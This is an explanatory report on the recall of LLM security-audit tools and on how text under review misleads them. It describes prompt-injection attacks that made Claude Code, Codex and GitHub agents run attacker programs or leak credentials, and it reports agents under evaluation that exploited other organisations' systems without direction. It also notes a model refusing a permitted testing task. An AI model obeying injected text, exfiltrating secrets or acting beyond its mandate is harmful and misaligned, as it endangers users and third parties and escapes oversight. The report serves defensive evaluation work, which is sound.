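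Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested newer models on 187 PrimeVul pairs. They chose short functions with flaws that are often visible inside the function, such as memory errors and divisions by zero, which should make the task easier. They ran DeepSeek's Flash model with and without reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before answering. Without reasoning, it found 45% of the vulnerable versions and cleared about 73% of the patched ones, an estimate based on the share of all functions it flagged. With reasoning, it found 78% of the vulnerable versions but cleared only 36% of the patched ones.

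Reasoning barely changed DeepSeek Flash's ability to tell vulnerable code from patched code. The percentage of vulnerable versions it flagged and the percentage of patched versions it cleared added up to about 118 without reasoning and 114 with it. A model that guesses would total about 100, however often it guesses "vulnerable". Recall rose because reasoning made the model more likely to flag any code, vulnerable or patched. With reasoning, it can't have got more than 36% of the pairs right, since a correct pair requires clearing the patched version.

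The model went wrong by overlooking things and by misjudging whether what it saw was dangerous, apparently not by misreading the code. In an earlier experiment on short Python programs, Liu and Gao checked 337 of its statements about program structure, such as whether a line can run, and found no errors. When they read its audits of C and C++ functions, its statements about individual lines were also almost always right.

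In a trial on 30 pairs, a checklist made the model less accurate. It got ten pairs right when told simply to work step by step, but only five or six when given a list of operations to check, because it tended to call a function safe once it had finished the list. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but a team that writes its own audit instructions should watch for this problem, since a list of what to look for may keep a model from looking for anything else.

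Stronger models seem to do better, at least on single functions. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, about half of them vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall at 92.3%, but it wrongly flagged 43.1% of the sound functions. The six models' false-alarm rates ranged from 15 to 46%. By the sum used above, Sonnet scores about 149, well ahead of the DeepSeek results, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison. Dahiya and colleagues also tested their own security model, which had the best overall score, so their harsh verdict on its rivals deserves some caution. They didn't score pairs, so it remains unclear how often the strongest models of 2026 can detect what a fix has changed.

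### Recall by type of flaw

An overall recall figure can hide a class of flaws that the auditor almost never finds. Four classes deserve particular attention, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Flaws spread over several files.** Risse and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of the vulnerabilities took effect in a different function from the one the programmers fixed. They also cite work that found detectors did substantially worse when they had to flag every function involved in a flaw. Both results concern older detectors, and functions rather than files, but the difficulty should only grow when the functions are further apart. An agent that can open other files would be better judged by how often it opens the right one before giving a verdict, but none of these tests measures that.

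Authorisation and business logic flaws are hard for any auditor to find because each line of code can be correct. For example, a shop's software may let a clerk approve a refund that the same clerk requested. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on the shop's rules, which may not be in the repository. The flaw is also often a missing line, so there is no dangerous code for a model to recognise.

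Dahiya and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They built five web applications with 118 known flaws, including broken access control, business logic errors and more technical flaws, and asked models to attack the running applications without seeing the source code. The commercial models found 4 to 8% of the flaws, or 10 to 19% with a controlled browser and other testing tools. These low rates cover all the flaw types together, and finding a flaw from outside is a different task from finding it in the code. GPT-5.4 also refused to continue in two or three runs out of five because it classified the task as an attack. If an audit model refused similarly, a poorly designed tool might record the lack of findings as a clean report.

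**Less common languages.** Direct evidence is thin here too, because the usual tests cover C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. Recall is probably lower in languages with little public code and few published fixes, but it also varies a lot among common languages. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on files with one flaw each. It found 94% of the flaws in C, 93% in JavaScript, 82% in C++ and only 51% in Python. Python is among the most widely published languages, so the amount of training material can't be the whole explanation. A supplier's figures may not apply to code in a rarer language.

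**Files with many flaws.** Pushkar and colleagues built their benchmark to find out whether models stop looking after the first few finds. They took real files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens and had a model, Qwen2.5-32B, insert one, three, five or nine flaws of different types. The models under test received a list of 25 common flaw types and had to name all those present. Recall changed as follows:

| Model | C, one flaw | C, nine flaws | Python, one flaw | Python, nine flaws |
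|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

(The table leaves out a fifth model, Mistral Small 3.2, because its published Python figures repeat its C figures digit for digit, presumably by mistake.)

The drop is large in C, and most of it comes early. Qwen2.5-72B already falls to 0.55 with three flaws per file. C++ and JavaScript show a similar pattern. Python shows hardly any drop, and Llama even improves, so the drop can't be a general effect of how models read long files.

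The benchmark has weaknesses that could account for part of the drop. Its answer key is the list of flaws that Qwen2.5-32B was told to insert. Fitting nine different flaws into one file is much harder than fitting in one, and if Qwen2.5-32B left some out, the benchmark counts each of them as a miss. Qwen2.5-72B named all nine flaws in 5.2% of the C files, but would have done so in only about 0.02% if it had found each flaw independently with a probability of 0.39. So it must have done very well on some files and badly on others. This could be because it sometimes stopped early, or because some files contained fewer flaws than the key listed. Precision is also suspiciously high, at or near 100% almost everywhere, although models in other tests frequently raise false alarms.

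It is unclear whether the models of 2026 behave the same way. The newest model in the benchmark dates from June 2025, and all five answered in a single pass, whereas current audit tools may use several reviewers or an agent. Until someone repeats the test with flaws that people have confirmed, an easy precaution is to audit a file again after fixing the flaws from the first audit, since a file with several known flaws is a poor candidate for quick approval anyway.

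### Finds do not measure recall

The test results above seem at odds with the news of 2026, when AI systems repeatedly found vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. *SoK* (2026), a November survey of language models' abilities in vulnerability research, describes the most striking case. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities there. The model-hosting company Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed this.

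Such finds are better evidence than a benchmark in one respect, because a model may have seen the benchmark's answers in training but can't simply recall a vulnerability that nobody has published. The finds also show that language models are capable of this work, contrary to the pessimistic reading of the 2024 results.

Counts of the vulnerabilities that AI auditors find don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many the same systems missed. If a tool reports 100 real vulnerabilities, its recall is 91% if the code contained 110 and 10% if it contained 1,000. Dahiya and colleagues report more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in public repositories, but recall is unknown there for the same reason.

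It is also easier to succeed at finding new vulnerabilities than at auditing. A searcher can choose the target, spend weeks on it, try thousands of ideas and discard those that fail. If 1% of ideas work, ten thousand attempts produce 100 finds. An auditor has to give a verdict on every change, usually within minutes, and the vulnerabilities it misses end up in the product.

Successful searches probably also favour flaws that are easy to confirm, which may make up most of a long list of confirmed finds. An agent can prove a memory error by making the program crash, but it needs the shop's rules to prove that a clerk shouldn't approve a refund. *SoK* cites a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in which three recent models fixed between 80 and 84%, but a model asked to fix a vulnerability is normally told that there is one, so these rates don't show how well models find vulnerabilities.

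### The value of a clean report

Recall matters to a team because it determines how much a clean report lowers the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Let v be the share of changes that contain a vulnerability, r the auditor's recall, and s the share of sound changes that it passes as clean. The probability that a change with a clean report is vulnerable is then

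v(1 − r) ÷ [v(1 − r) + (1 − v)s]

If 100 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, an auditor that passes 90% of the sound ones gives clean reports to 810 of them. An auditor with a recall of 0.9 also passes 10 vulnerable changes, so the risk that a change with a clean report is vulnerable is 10 ÷ 820, or 1.2%. One with a recall of 0.3 passes 70 vulnerable changes, and the risk is 70 ÷ 880, or 8.0%. The risk without an audit is 10%, so the second auditor reduces it very little, although its reports look just like the first one's.

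The same formula can be applied to the published results, again assuming that 10% of changes are vulnerable:

| Auditor and test | Recall | Sound code passed | Changes that get a clean report | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PrimeVul pairs (Ding and colleagues) | 67% | 37% | 37% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek Flash without reasoning, PrimeVul pairs (Liu and Gao) | 45% | about 73% | 71% | 7.7% |
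| DeepSeek Flash with reasoning, PrimeVul pairs (Liu and Gao) | 78% | 36% | 35% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single functions (Dahiya and colleagues) | 92% | 57% | 52% | 1.5% |
| Dahiya and colleagues' own model, single functions | about 85% | 90% | 83% | 1.9% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The sound code in the PrimeVul tests is patched code that closely resembles the vulnerable versions, while most of a team's sound changes are easier to clear. The 10% share of vulnerable changes is also an assumption. If the share is 1%, all the risks in the table fall below 1%, but the auditor still removes roughly the same proportion of the original risk.

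The last two rows show a trade-off that precision does not capture. Sonnet raises so many false alarms that almost half of all changes would need another look, and developers would soon complain. But its clean reports are slightly more reliable than those of the other model, which raises fewer alarms because it is designed to answer "safe" when in doubt. Recall should matter more to a team that relies on clean reports to decide what to ship than to a team that only wants useful comments.

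The calculation is unreliable when the auditor has a blind spot, because the formula uses an average. Suppose the auditor with a recall of 0.9 finds every vulnerability except authorisation flaws, which it never finds. Of the 1,000 changes, 50 touch authorisation code and 10 of those are vulnerable, so the risk for such a change is 20% before the audit. The auditor passes all 10 vulnerable changes and 36 of the 40 sound ones, so the risk after a clean report is 10 ÷ 46, or 22%. The risk rises slightly because the auditor held back only sound changes. For the other 950 changes, a clean report means there is no vulnerability. The team sees the same clean report in both cases, and running the audit again would not change either figure.

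## How the material under review can mislead the auditor

Text that accompanies the code can also cause an audit model to miss a flaw it would normally find. This text includes the pull request's title, description and commit messages, as well as comments and documentation in the files. The audit tool may also add findings from other scanners. Any of this text can be wrong, by mistake or on purpose.

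### Code and text in one input

A compiler discards comments before it translates a program, so a false comment can't change what the program does. A language model, however, receives the team's instructions, the code, the comments and the description as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the team's instructions more weight than text in the files. But the model computes its answer from the whole sequence, and nothing forces it to disregard an instruction placed in the material under review. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, thinks no model update can fix this. Training does seem to help, though. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) cites research in which special training cut the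 success rate of such attacks to about zero. That figure covers only the attacks tested, and researchers have since found others that work on newer models.

Telling the model to ignore all the text would discard much that is useful. For example, a description explains what a change is for, which an auditor needs to know to spot a mistake in business logic.

Misleading text can be a command or a claim. A command aimed at the model is a prompt injection, like the one in the tampered Trivy extension. A false assurance is an untrue claim that a piece of code is safe or that a check exists. It contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it.

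Misleading text can change the verdict of any audit model. If the model is an agent that runs commands, the text can also cause it to do something harmful, such as running an attacker's program. The two problems need different defences.

### Telling the model that the code is safe

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how far a bare statement about the code can shift a verdict. They took 250 vulnerable–patched pairs of files from real projects. Three of the vulnerable files turned out to be empty placeholders, which left 497 files. Six models judged every file under five prompts, making 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two suggested or asserted that it had none. The table compares the neutral prompt with the outright assertion of safety:

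| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Patched files cleared, neutral | Patched files cleared, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 31.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 4.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 7.2% | 33.6% |
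| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.0% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o mini's detection rate collapsed, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by only 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The milder suggestion that the code was secure barely affected either Claude 4.5 model.

The high detection rates under the neutral prompt overstate how well the models identified vulnerable code, because most of them also flagged nearly all the patched files. For each model, the percentage of vulnerable files flagged plus the percentage of patched files cleared was between 100 and 108, where guessing would give about 100. With the assertion of safety, the sums were between 102 and 121. The assertion therefore mainly made the models less likely to flag files, and did not make them worse at distinguishing vulnerable files from patched ones. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested other cues, such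 as who wrote the code and what an earlier analysis had concluded, and reached a similar conclusion about eight models, according to Liu and Gao.

The models also reached many correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared every correct detection with the actual fix and found that, under the neutral prompt, between 46% (Opus 4.5) and 71% (3.5 Haiku) pointed to something other than the known vulnerability. Some of these detections may have identified other real bugs, since a quarter of the 240 flags the researchers checked on patched files were genuine. Still, a developer who investigates the wrong problem may not find the known vulnerability.

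The better models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, found the known flaw about as often when told that the code was safe as they did under the neutral prompt. Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and gave the right reason in 54% of those cases, so it found the known flaw in about 52% of the files. When told that the code was safe, it found the flaw in about 55%. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 41% and 44%. The flags these two models lost were mostly ones for which they had given the wrong reason. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, named the right flaw in only 8 of 247 files after being told that the code was safe.

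None of the six models is current. The statement also appeared in the prompt, where a model is supposed to take the operator at their word. An outsider normally can't write there, but the team's own audit instructions may do some of the same damage if they say that someone has already reviewed a module.

### Removing the descriptions

The same study then tested two popular review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, and found that misleading text around a change could get 32 of 33 known vulnerabilities approved.

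As a simple defence, Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the description of each approved change and reran the review, which restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Deleting the commit message and comments as well restored it in 12 of the other 16. The last four had already passed review with a neutral description, so the misleading text wasn't the cause. One of them affected only a configuration that the software's makers advise against. The other three passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit, which rejected all three once the researchers emulated a fix.

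Deleting only the description worked much better for Claude Code (12 of 17 cases) than for CodeRabbit (4 of 15), so a team should not assume that one field is the only problem. An audit tool could easily remove all of this text, but the auditor could then no longer compare a change with its stated purpose.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also suggest switching off AI security review for contributions from people the project doesn't know, because the AI review may give false confidence. That goes further than necessary if a person reviews those contributions anyway. The tool's warnings are still useful, as long as nobody skips the human review because the tool found nothing.

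### True and false notes about the same code

In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested statements that a model could check by reading the function, unlike a general statement that the code is safe.

They wrote a static analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function, such as reading from an array. For each one it notes what the code guarantees at that point and what it doesn't. A note might say, for example, that an earlier line has already rejected negative positions in the array. Liu and Gao then created two kinds of false note:

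- A false assurance, attached to the vulnerable version of a function, claimed that the missing check existed and cited a line number.
- A false alarm, attached to the patched version, claimed that an existing check was missing or gave no protection.

They compared the verdicts with those from true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from the truth of the notes and not from their presence. The whole study used 916 vulnerable–patched pairs, eleven model configurations from four suppliers and 16,572 audits. The first four configurations gave these results:

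| Model | Vulnerable code found, true notes | Vulnerable code found, false assurances | Patched code cleared, true notes | Patched code cleared, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash without reasoning | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning (under 30 functions) | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

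False assurances lowered DeepSeek Flash's recall by 11 points when it ran without reasoning. DeepSeek Flash cleared more of the patched code after reading false alarms, which were designed to have the opposite effect. It typically went to the operation named in the alarm, found the check there and dismissed the warning. When it read a note claiming that a check existed, it more often repeated the claim without looking for the check.

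Recall is a poor measure of this effect for a model that flags almost everything, because a false alarm can't make it flag much more. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = share of "safe" verdicts with false assurances − share with true notes

alarm shift = share of "vulnerable" verdicts with false alarms − share with true notes

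A test of this on seven new models used a prediction and an analysis script written beforehand, though no outsider confirmed the date. The average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06. The gap between the two was positive for every model except Kimi K2.6, which flagged most code regardless of the notes. False assurances significantly lowered recall for four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drops.

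The size of the effect varies a lot between samples. Qwen Plus seemed unaffected in the table, but on another 141 functions its recall fell from 89% to 78%. DeepSeek Flash's recall fell by 6 points on the same functions, which was not statistically significant. When Liu and Gao pooled all their samples, both models lost about 8 points. That is probably a better guide than the 19-point maximum, although they decided to pool the samples after seeing the data.

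### Why false alarms get more scrutiny

In its answers, DeepSeek Flash without reasoning disputed 80% of the false alarms but 28% of the false assurances, by a conservative count. Qwen Plus was an exception and disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

One possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to disprove than false alarms. A model can disprove an alarm by finding one check, but to disprove an assurance it has to establish that no check exists. Liu and Gao tested this explanation by asking DeepSeek Flash only to check the notes. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, but only 2% of the true guarantees. So the model could usually disprove a false assurance when asked to, but often didn't check it during an audit. Difficulty still has some effect. Among 57 functions tested with both kinds of false note, the model rejected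 every false alarm for 48 and every false assurance for only 36.

The finding matters most for tools that combine a language model with a conventional scanner. If the scanner only flags possible problems, the model will probably check many of them. If it also reports that a value is within bounds or that a code path can't run, the model may accept an error and report the code as clean. An out-of-date scan can produce the same false assurance as an attacker. Even true notes were not very useful. Showing every true note to the two DeepSeek Flash configurations raised their accuracy by about 2 points, which could be chance.

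### Checking each claim in a separate call

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The one they finally chose divides the work between two calls to the model:

1. The first call receives the function and the notes. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that settles the question. It gives no verdict on the function.
2. The second call does the audit. It receives the confirmed claims, the unclear ones marked as such, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

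They tested this once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek Flash found rose from 0.54 to 0.66. It gained 23 functions and lost 6, and its accuracy with true notes didn't change. The likely reason is that an assurance gives an auditor a reason to stop examining one operation and move on to the next, whereas the first call's only task is to examine the code. Liu and Gao's data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

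For Qwen Plus, the share rose from 0.78 to 0.84, with 15 functions gained and 7 lost. The gain could be chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time if the extra call had no effect. Qwen Plus started from a higher share, so it had less to recover, and the extra call also changed its behaviour less. DeepSeek Flash disputed a note in 56 of 141 answers before the change and 114 after it, while the number for Qwen Plus hardly changed.

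A better prompt would be a simpler remedy, and at first one seemed to work. Liu and Gao reworded every guarantee as a claim for the model to verify, and the share of vulnerable functions it found rose from 0.64 to 0.82. On a fresh set of pairs, the share rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, with 10 functions gained and 5 lost, which could easily be chance. They had chosen the wording because it scored best of four on the same 83 functions that produced the first result. When a team tries several prompts on a small test set and keeps the best, its score is usually partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new functions. False assurances also did slightly less harm in the fresh set, so the new prompt had less to repair.

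Several other obvious fixes were disappointing. Printing the cited line of code next to each note didn't help, even where the line plainly contradicted the note. Deleting all guarantees didn't help when they were false, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true. Dropping the refuted claims worked less well than listing them as refuted.

Checking claims separately doubles the number of calls. It also covers only claims that can be checked against the available code. Liu and Gao tested only isolated C and C++ functions. If, according to a comment, another system has already checked the input, the first call can only mark the claim as unclear. A careful team would treat such a claim as unproven until somebody looks at the other system.

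### Do false comments work?

Thornton found that false comments made almost no difference to whether models detected flaws. He wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and made several versions of each, from one with no comments to one with comments claiming that a security team had approved the code. Eight models judged them in 9,366 evaluations. Compared with uncommented code, the false comments changed detection rates by between −4 and +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. With false comments, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws they had found in the uncommented code and found 13 they had missed there, which is consistent with random variation.

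This is good evidence that a crude false comment won't reliably hide an obvious flaw from a recent commercial model. It doesn't contradict the other experiments as much as it seems to, for several reasons:

- All 100 programs were vulnerable. A model that flags everything would score 100% with or without comments, and the file experiment showed that some models come close to that.
- Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained a suitable keyword, so a model could sometimes score by naming the right type of flaw for the wrong reason.
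- The test was too small to rule out modest effects. If false comments had hidden five flaws in a hundred and revealed none, the result would still have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063).
- Thornton wrote the comments once and didn't revise them. He says himself that the results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the model.

People have already tried this on real systems. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found customers' scripts containing thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI reviewers. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test in which the company inserted similar notices into 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them. Moderate numbers of notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but very large numbers made some models more suspicious. File size had a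 larger effect than the notices, with detection at 12 to 18% for files over 3 MB and close to 100% for those under 500 KB. Recognising a malicious script is a different task from finding a vulnerability, but a team should still check how its audit tool copes with very large files. Some models also returned garbled answers when a script contained too many notices, and a pipeline should treat an unreadable answer as an audit that didn't run.

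Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the audit, while Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he removed them. His case is weak because DeepSeek had also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and by his own statistical test, the drop could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better without comments.

*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026), a study of software that moves assets between blockchains, provides better evidence for keeping comments. Honest comments helped all six model configurations diagnose flaws, but mainly where a comment named the missing check. With comments, Gemma 4 31B's correct diagnoses of one kind of flaw rose from 5 in 100 to 90. For another kind, which no comment mentioned, the total across all six configurations fell from 30 in 600 to 20. The models were partly reading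 the answer in the comments, and few programmers who knew that a check was missing would write a comment about it instead of adding the check.

A reasonable compromise is to audit the code twice, with and without comments, and keep the findings from both runs. Thornton's models found 96.1% of the flaws this way, compared with 93.2% when he only removed the comments. Auditing twice costs twice as much and will probably produce more false alarms, so it makes most sense for login, payment and encryption code. He got his best result, 96.9%, by giving the models a conventional scanner's warnings to verify. But he had chosen only flaws that such scanners can detect, so the warnings nearly always identified the flaw.

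### When the auditor can act

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, published an attack triggered by a security audit. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf hid instructions in the files of an open-source library and asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check the library for security problems. Both agents ran the attacker's program on the user's machine. The attack worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and with GPT-5.5 in Codex. This proof of concept shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

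Both tools were standard installations, but with a mode switched on that lets the agent approve its own commands (The Hacker News, 2026). A classifier checks each command, and the user gets a permission request only for those it classifies as risky. It is understandable that suppliers offer this mode, since Anthropic says users approve 93% of permission requests anyway, according to Cyber Security News, so the requests may not have been much of a safeguard. But the classifier is also a model that reads text the attacker may have written. Mahammadli told Infosecurity Magazine that the more advanced models sometimes detected that something was wrong and ran the program anyway.

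In April, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a related attack called "Comment and Control". It worked against three agents that run on GitHub Actions: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Instructions in the titles and comments of pull requests and issues led the agents to reveal credentials. SecurityWeek reports that the Claude tool could publish stolen credentials as if they were a security finding. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that such workflows start automatically when somebody opens a pull request or an issue, so nobody has to ask for an audit first.

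The suppliers' responses left users poorly informed. *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, published by VibecodedThis, reports that all three paid Guan a reward for the April findings but published no security advisories and assigned no CVE numbers (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). Scanners that look up known vulnerabilities would therefore not have warned a team that had pinned an affected version. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the July attack fell outside the scope of both companies' disclosure policies. Milanov and Khlaaf told the companies about it anyway and offered to help them verify it.

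The AI Now Institute wants governments to reconsider using such agents for cyber defence in critical infrastructure and national security. Mahammadli thinks the problem is narrower and comes from giving one process untrusted text, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems. His diagnosis fits both attacks better, since each would have achieved little if any one of the three had been missing. It also gives a team a way to address the problem without abandoning the tools.

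### Isolation, permissions and credentials

Isolation means running the agent on a disposable machine, real or virtual, that can't reach the developer's files or the company network. The July attack might still have run its program there, but the program would have found little except the library it came with. Isolation also limits what a tampered package can steal. Vaughan (2026) argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings already block the July attack. This is one practitioner's analysis, and it doesn't apply to users who switch on the self-approving mode that AI Now tested.

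If an agent follows a false instruction, minimal permissions stop it from changing code, approving a pull request or publishing a release. They are less effective against "Comment and Control", an attack that used comments to get credentials out, because a reviewer must be able to post comments. Blocking unfamiliar internet addresses wouldn't have helped, since the stolen data never had to leave GitHub. A safer design would have the agent write its findings to a file, which ordinary software would search for anything resembling a password before posting the findings.

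Withholding credentials is the most dependable protection against theft, because it works even if every other safeguard fails. GitHub Actions by default gives no secrets to pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, a repost of a press report. But an agent needs a key to reach its own model, so teams are tempted to override the default. They can instead keep the key in a small relay program outside the agent's machine. The relay adds the key to the agent's requests and forwards them to the model's supplier. An injected instruction could still waste money by making the agent send needless requests, so the relay should have a spending limit.

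## When a second auditor or a human reviewer helps

Isolating an audit tool and withholding credentials from it limits the damage it can do but doesn't reduce the number of flaws it misses. The usual remedy is a second review by another tool or a person, which helps only if it finds flaws that the first one missed.

### Independent errors

Two auditors' errors are independent if knowing that one missed a flaw tells you nothing about whether the other missed it. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates, the shares of real vulnerabilities that each fails to report. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both miss exactly the same flaws. If the team acts on a report from either auditor, only the flaws that both miss get through. Their share is

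m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

If two auditors each miss 20% of flaws, both miss the same 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 12% when ρ = 0.5. This correlation can matter more than the quality of the second auditor. If the first auditor misses 20%, adding a second that misses 10% leaves 8% of flaws undetected when ρ = 0.5. Adding one that misses 30% leaves 6% when ρ = 0.

Two auditors' errors can be correlated even if the auditors have nothing in common. Suppose 80% of flaws are easy and each auditor misses 5% of those, while 20% are hard and each misses 80% of those. Each auditor then misses 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both auditors miss the same 13% of flaws, because both do badly on the hard ones.

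Buying from a second supplier therefore doesn't guarantee independence, and the second product may not even contain a different model. GitHub's Copilot can run Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic sells a scanner of its own. Model names are no better guide. "DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B" is a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1. Suppliers also train on much of the same public code. (Diverse double-compiling runs into a similar difficulty when the two compilers have too much in common.)

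Acting on either auditor's report also produces more false alarms. If each auditor wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, independently of the other, the pair wrongly flags 19% of them. A majority vote among three such auditors would wrongly flag only 2.8%. But if each auditor independently misses 20% of flaws, the vote misses 10.4%, compared with 4% for the pair. Acting on any report is therefore better for a team that ships code whenever the audit finds nothing, while voting suits a team that wants fewer comments.

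### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software when they tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

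*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on a million random inputs. The researchers compared the results with those of another program they had already tested heavily.

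Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Neither mistake was caused by the specification, and programs from different universities had faults in common.

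The most persistent critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that students had written small programs casually, with too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own later experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

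In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that their critics counted identical faults, but that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The critics published no test of independence, and their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. The strongest part of the reply is a replication, NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. Its team, which included Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

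The objection about students and small programs still has some force, because nobody knows how strongly errors in large professional programs would correlate. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they studied, and they never claimed that extra versions are useless. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million, and a majority vote among three failed about 40 times. That is a big improvement, although the expected rate would have been about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

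Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. This is rarely a problem for audit tools because they miss so many flaws. In a test with 200 known flaws, both reviewers would miss 8 at a joint miss rate of 4% and 24 at 12%, a difference a team can detect.

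### Combining language models

Language models make correlated errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to verdicts with only two options, since two wrong verdicts on the same code always agree. Models with the same supplier or architecture tended to have more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across suppliers. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to pair the two strongest models on the market.

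Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, had ten open-weight models vote on vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel. With a threshold of seven votes, the count of correct verdicts was as follows:

| Auditor | Vulnerable samples flagged | Patched samples cleared | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 286 | 17 | 303 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88 | 210 | 298 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 146 | 174 | 320 |
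| All ten models, seven votes needed | 179 | 136 | 315 |

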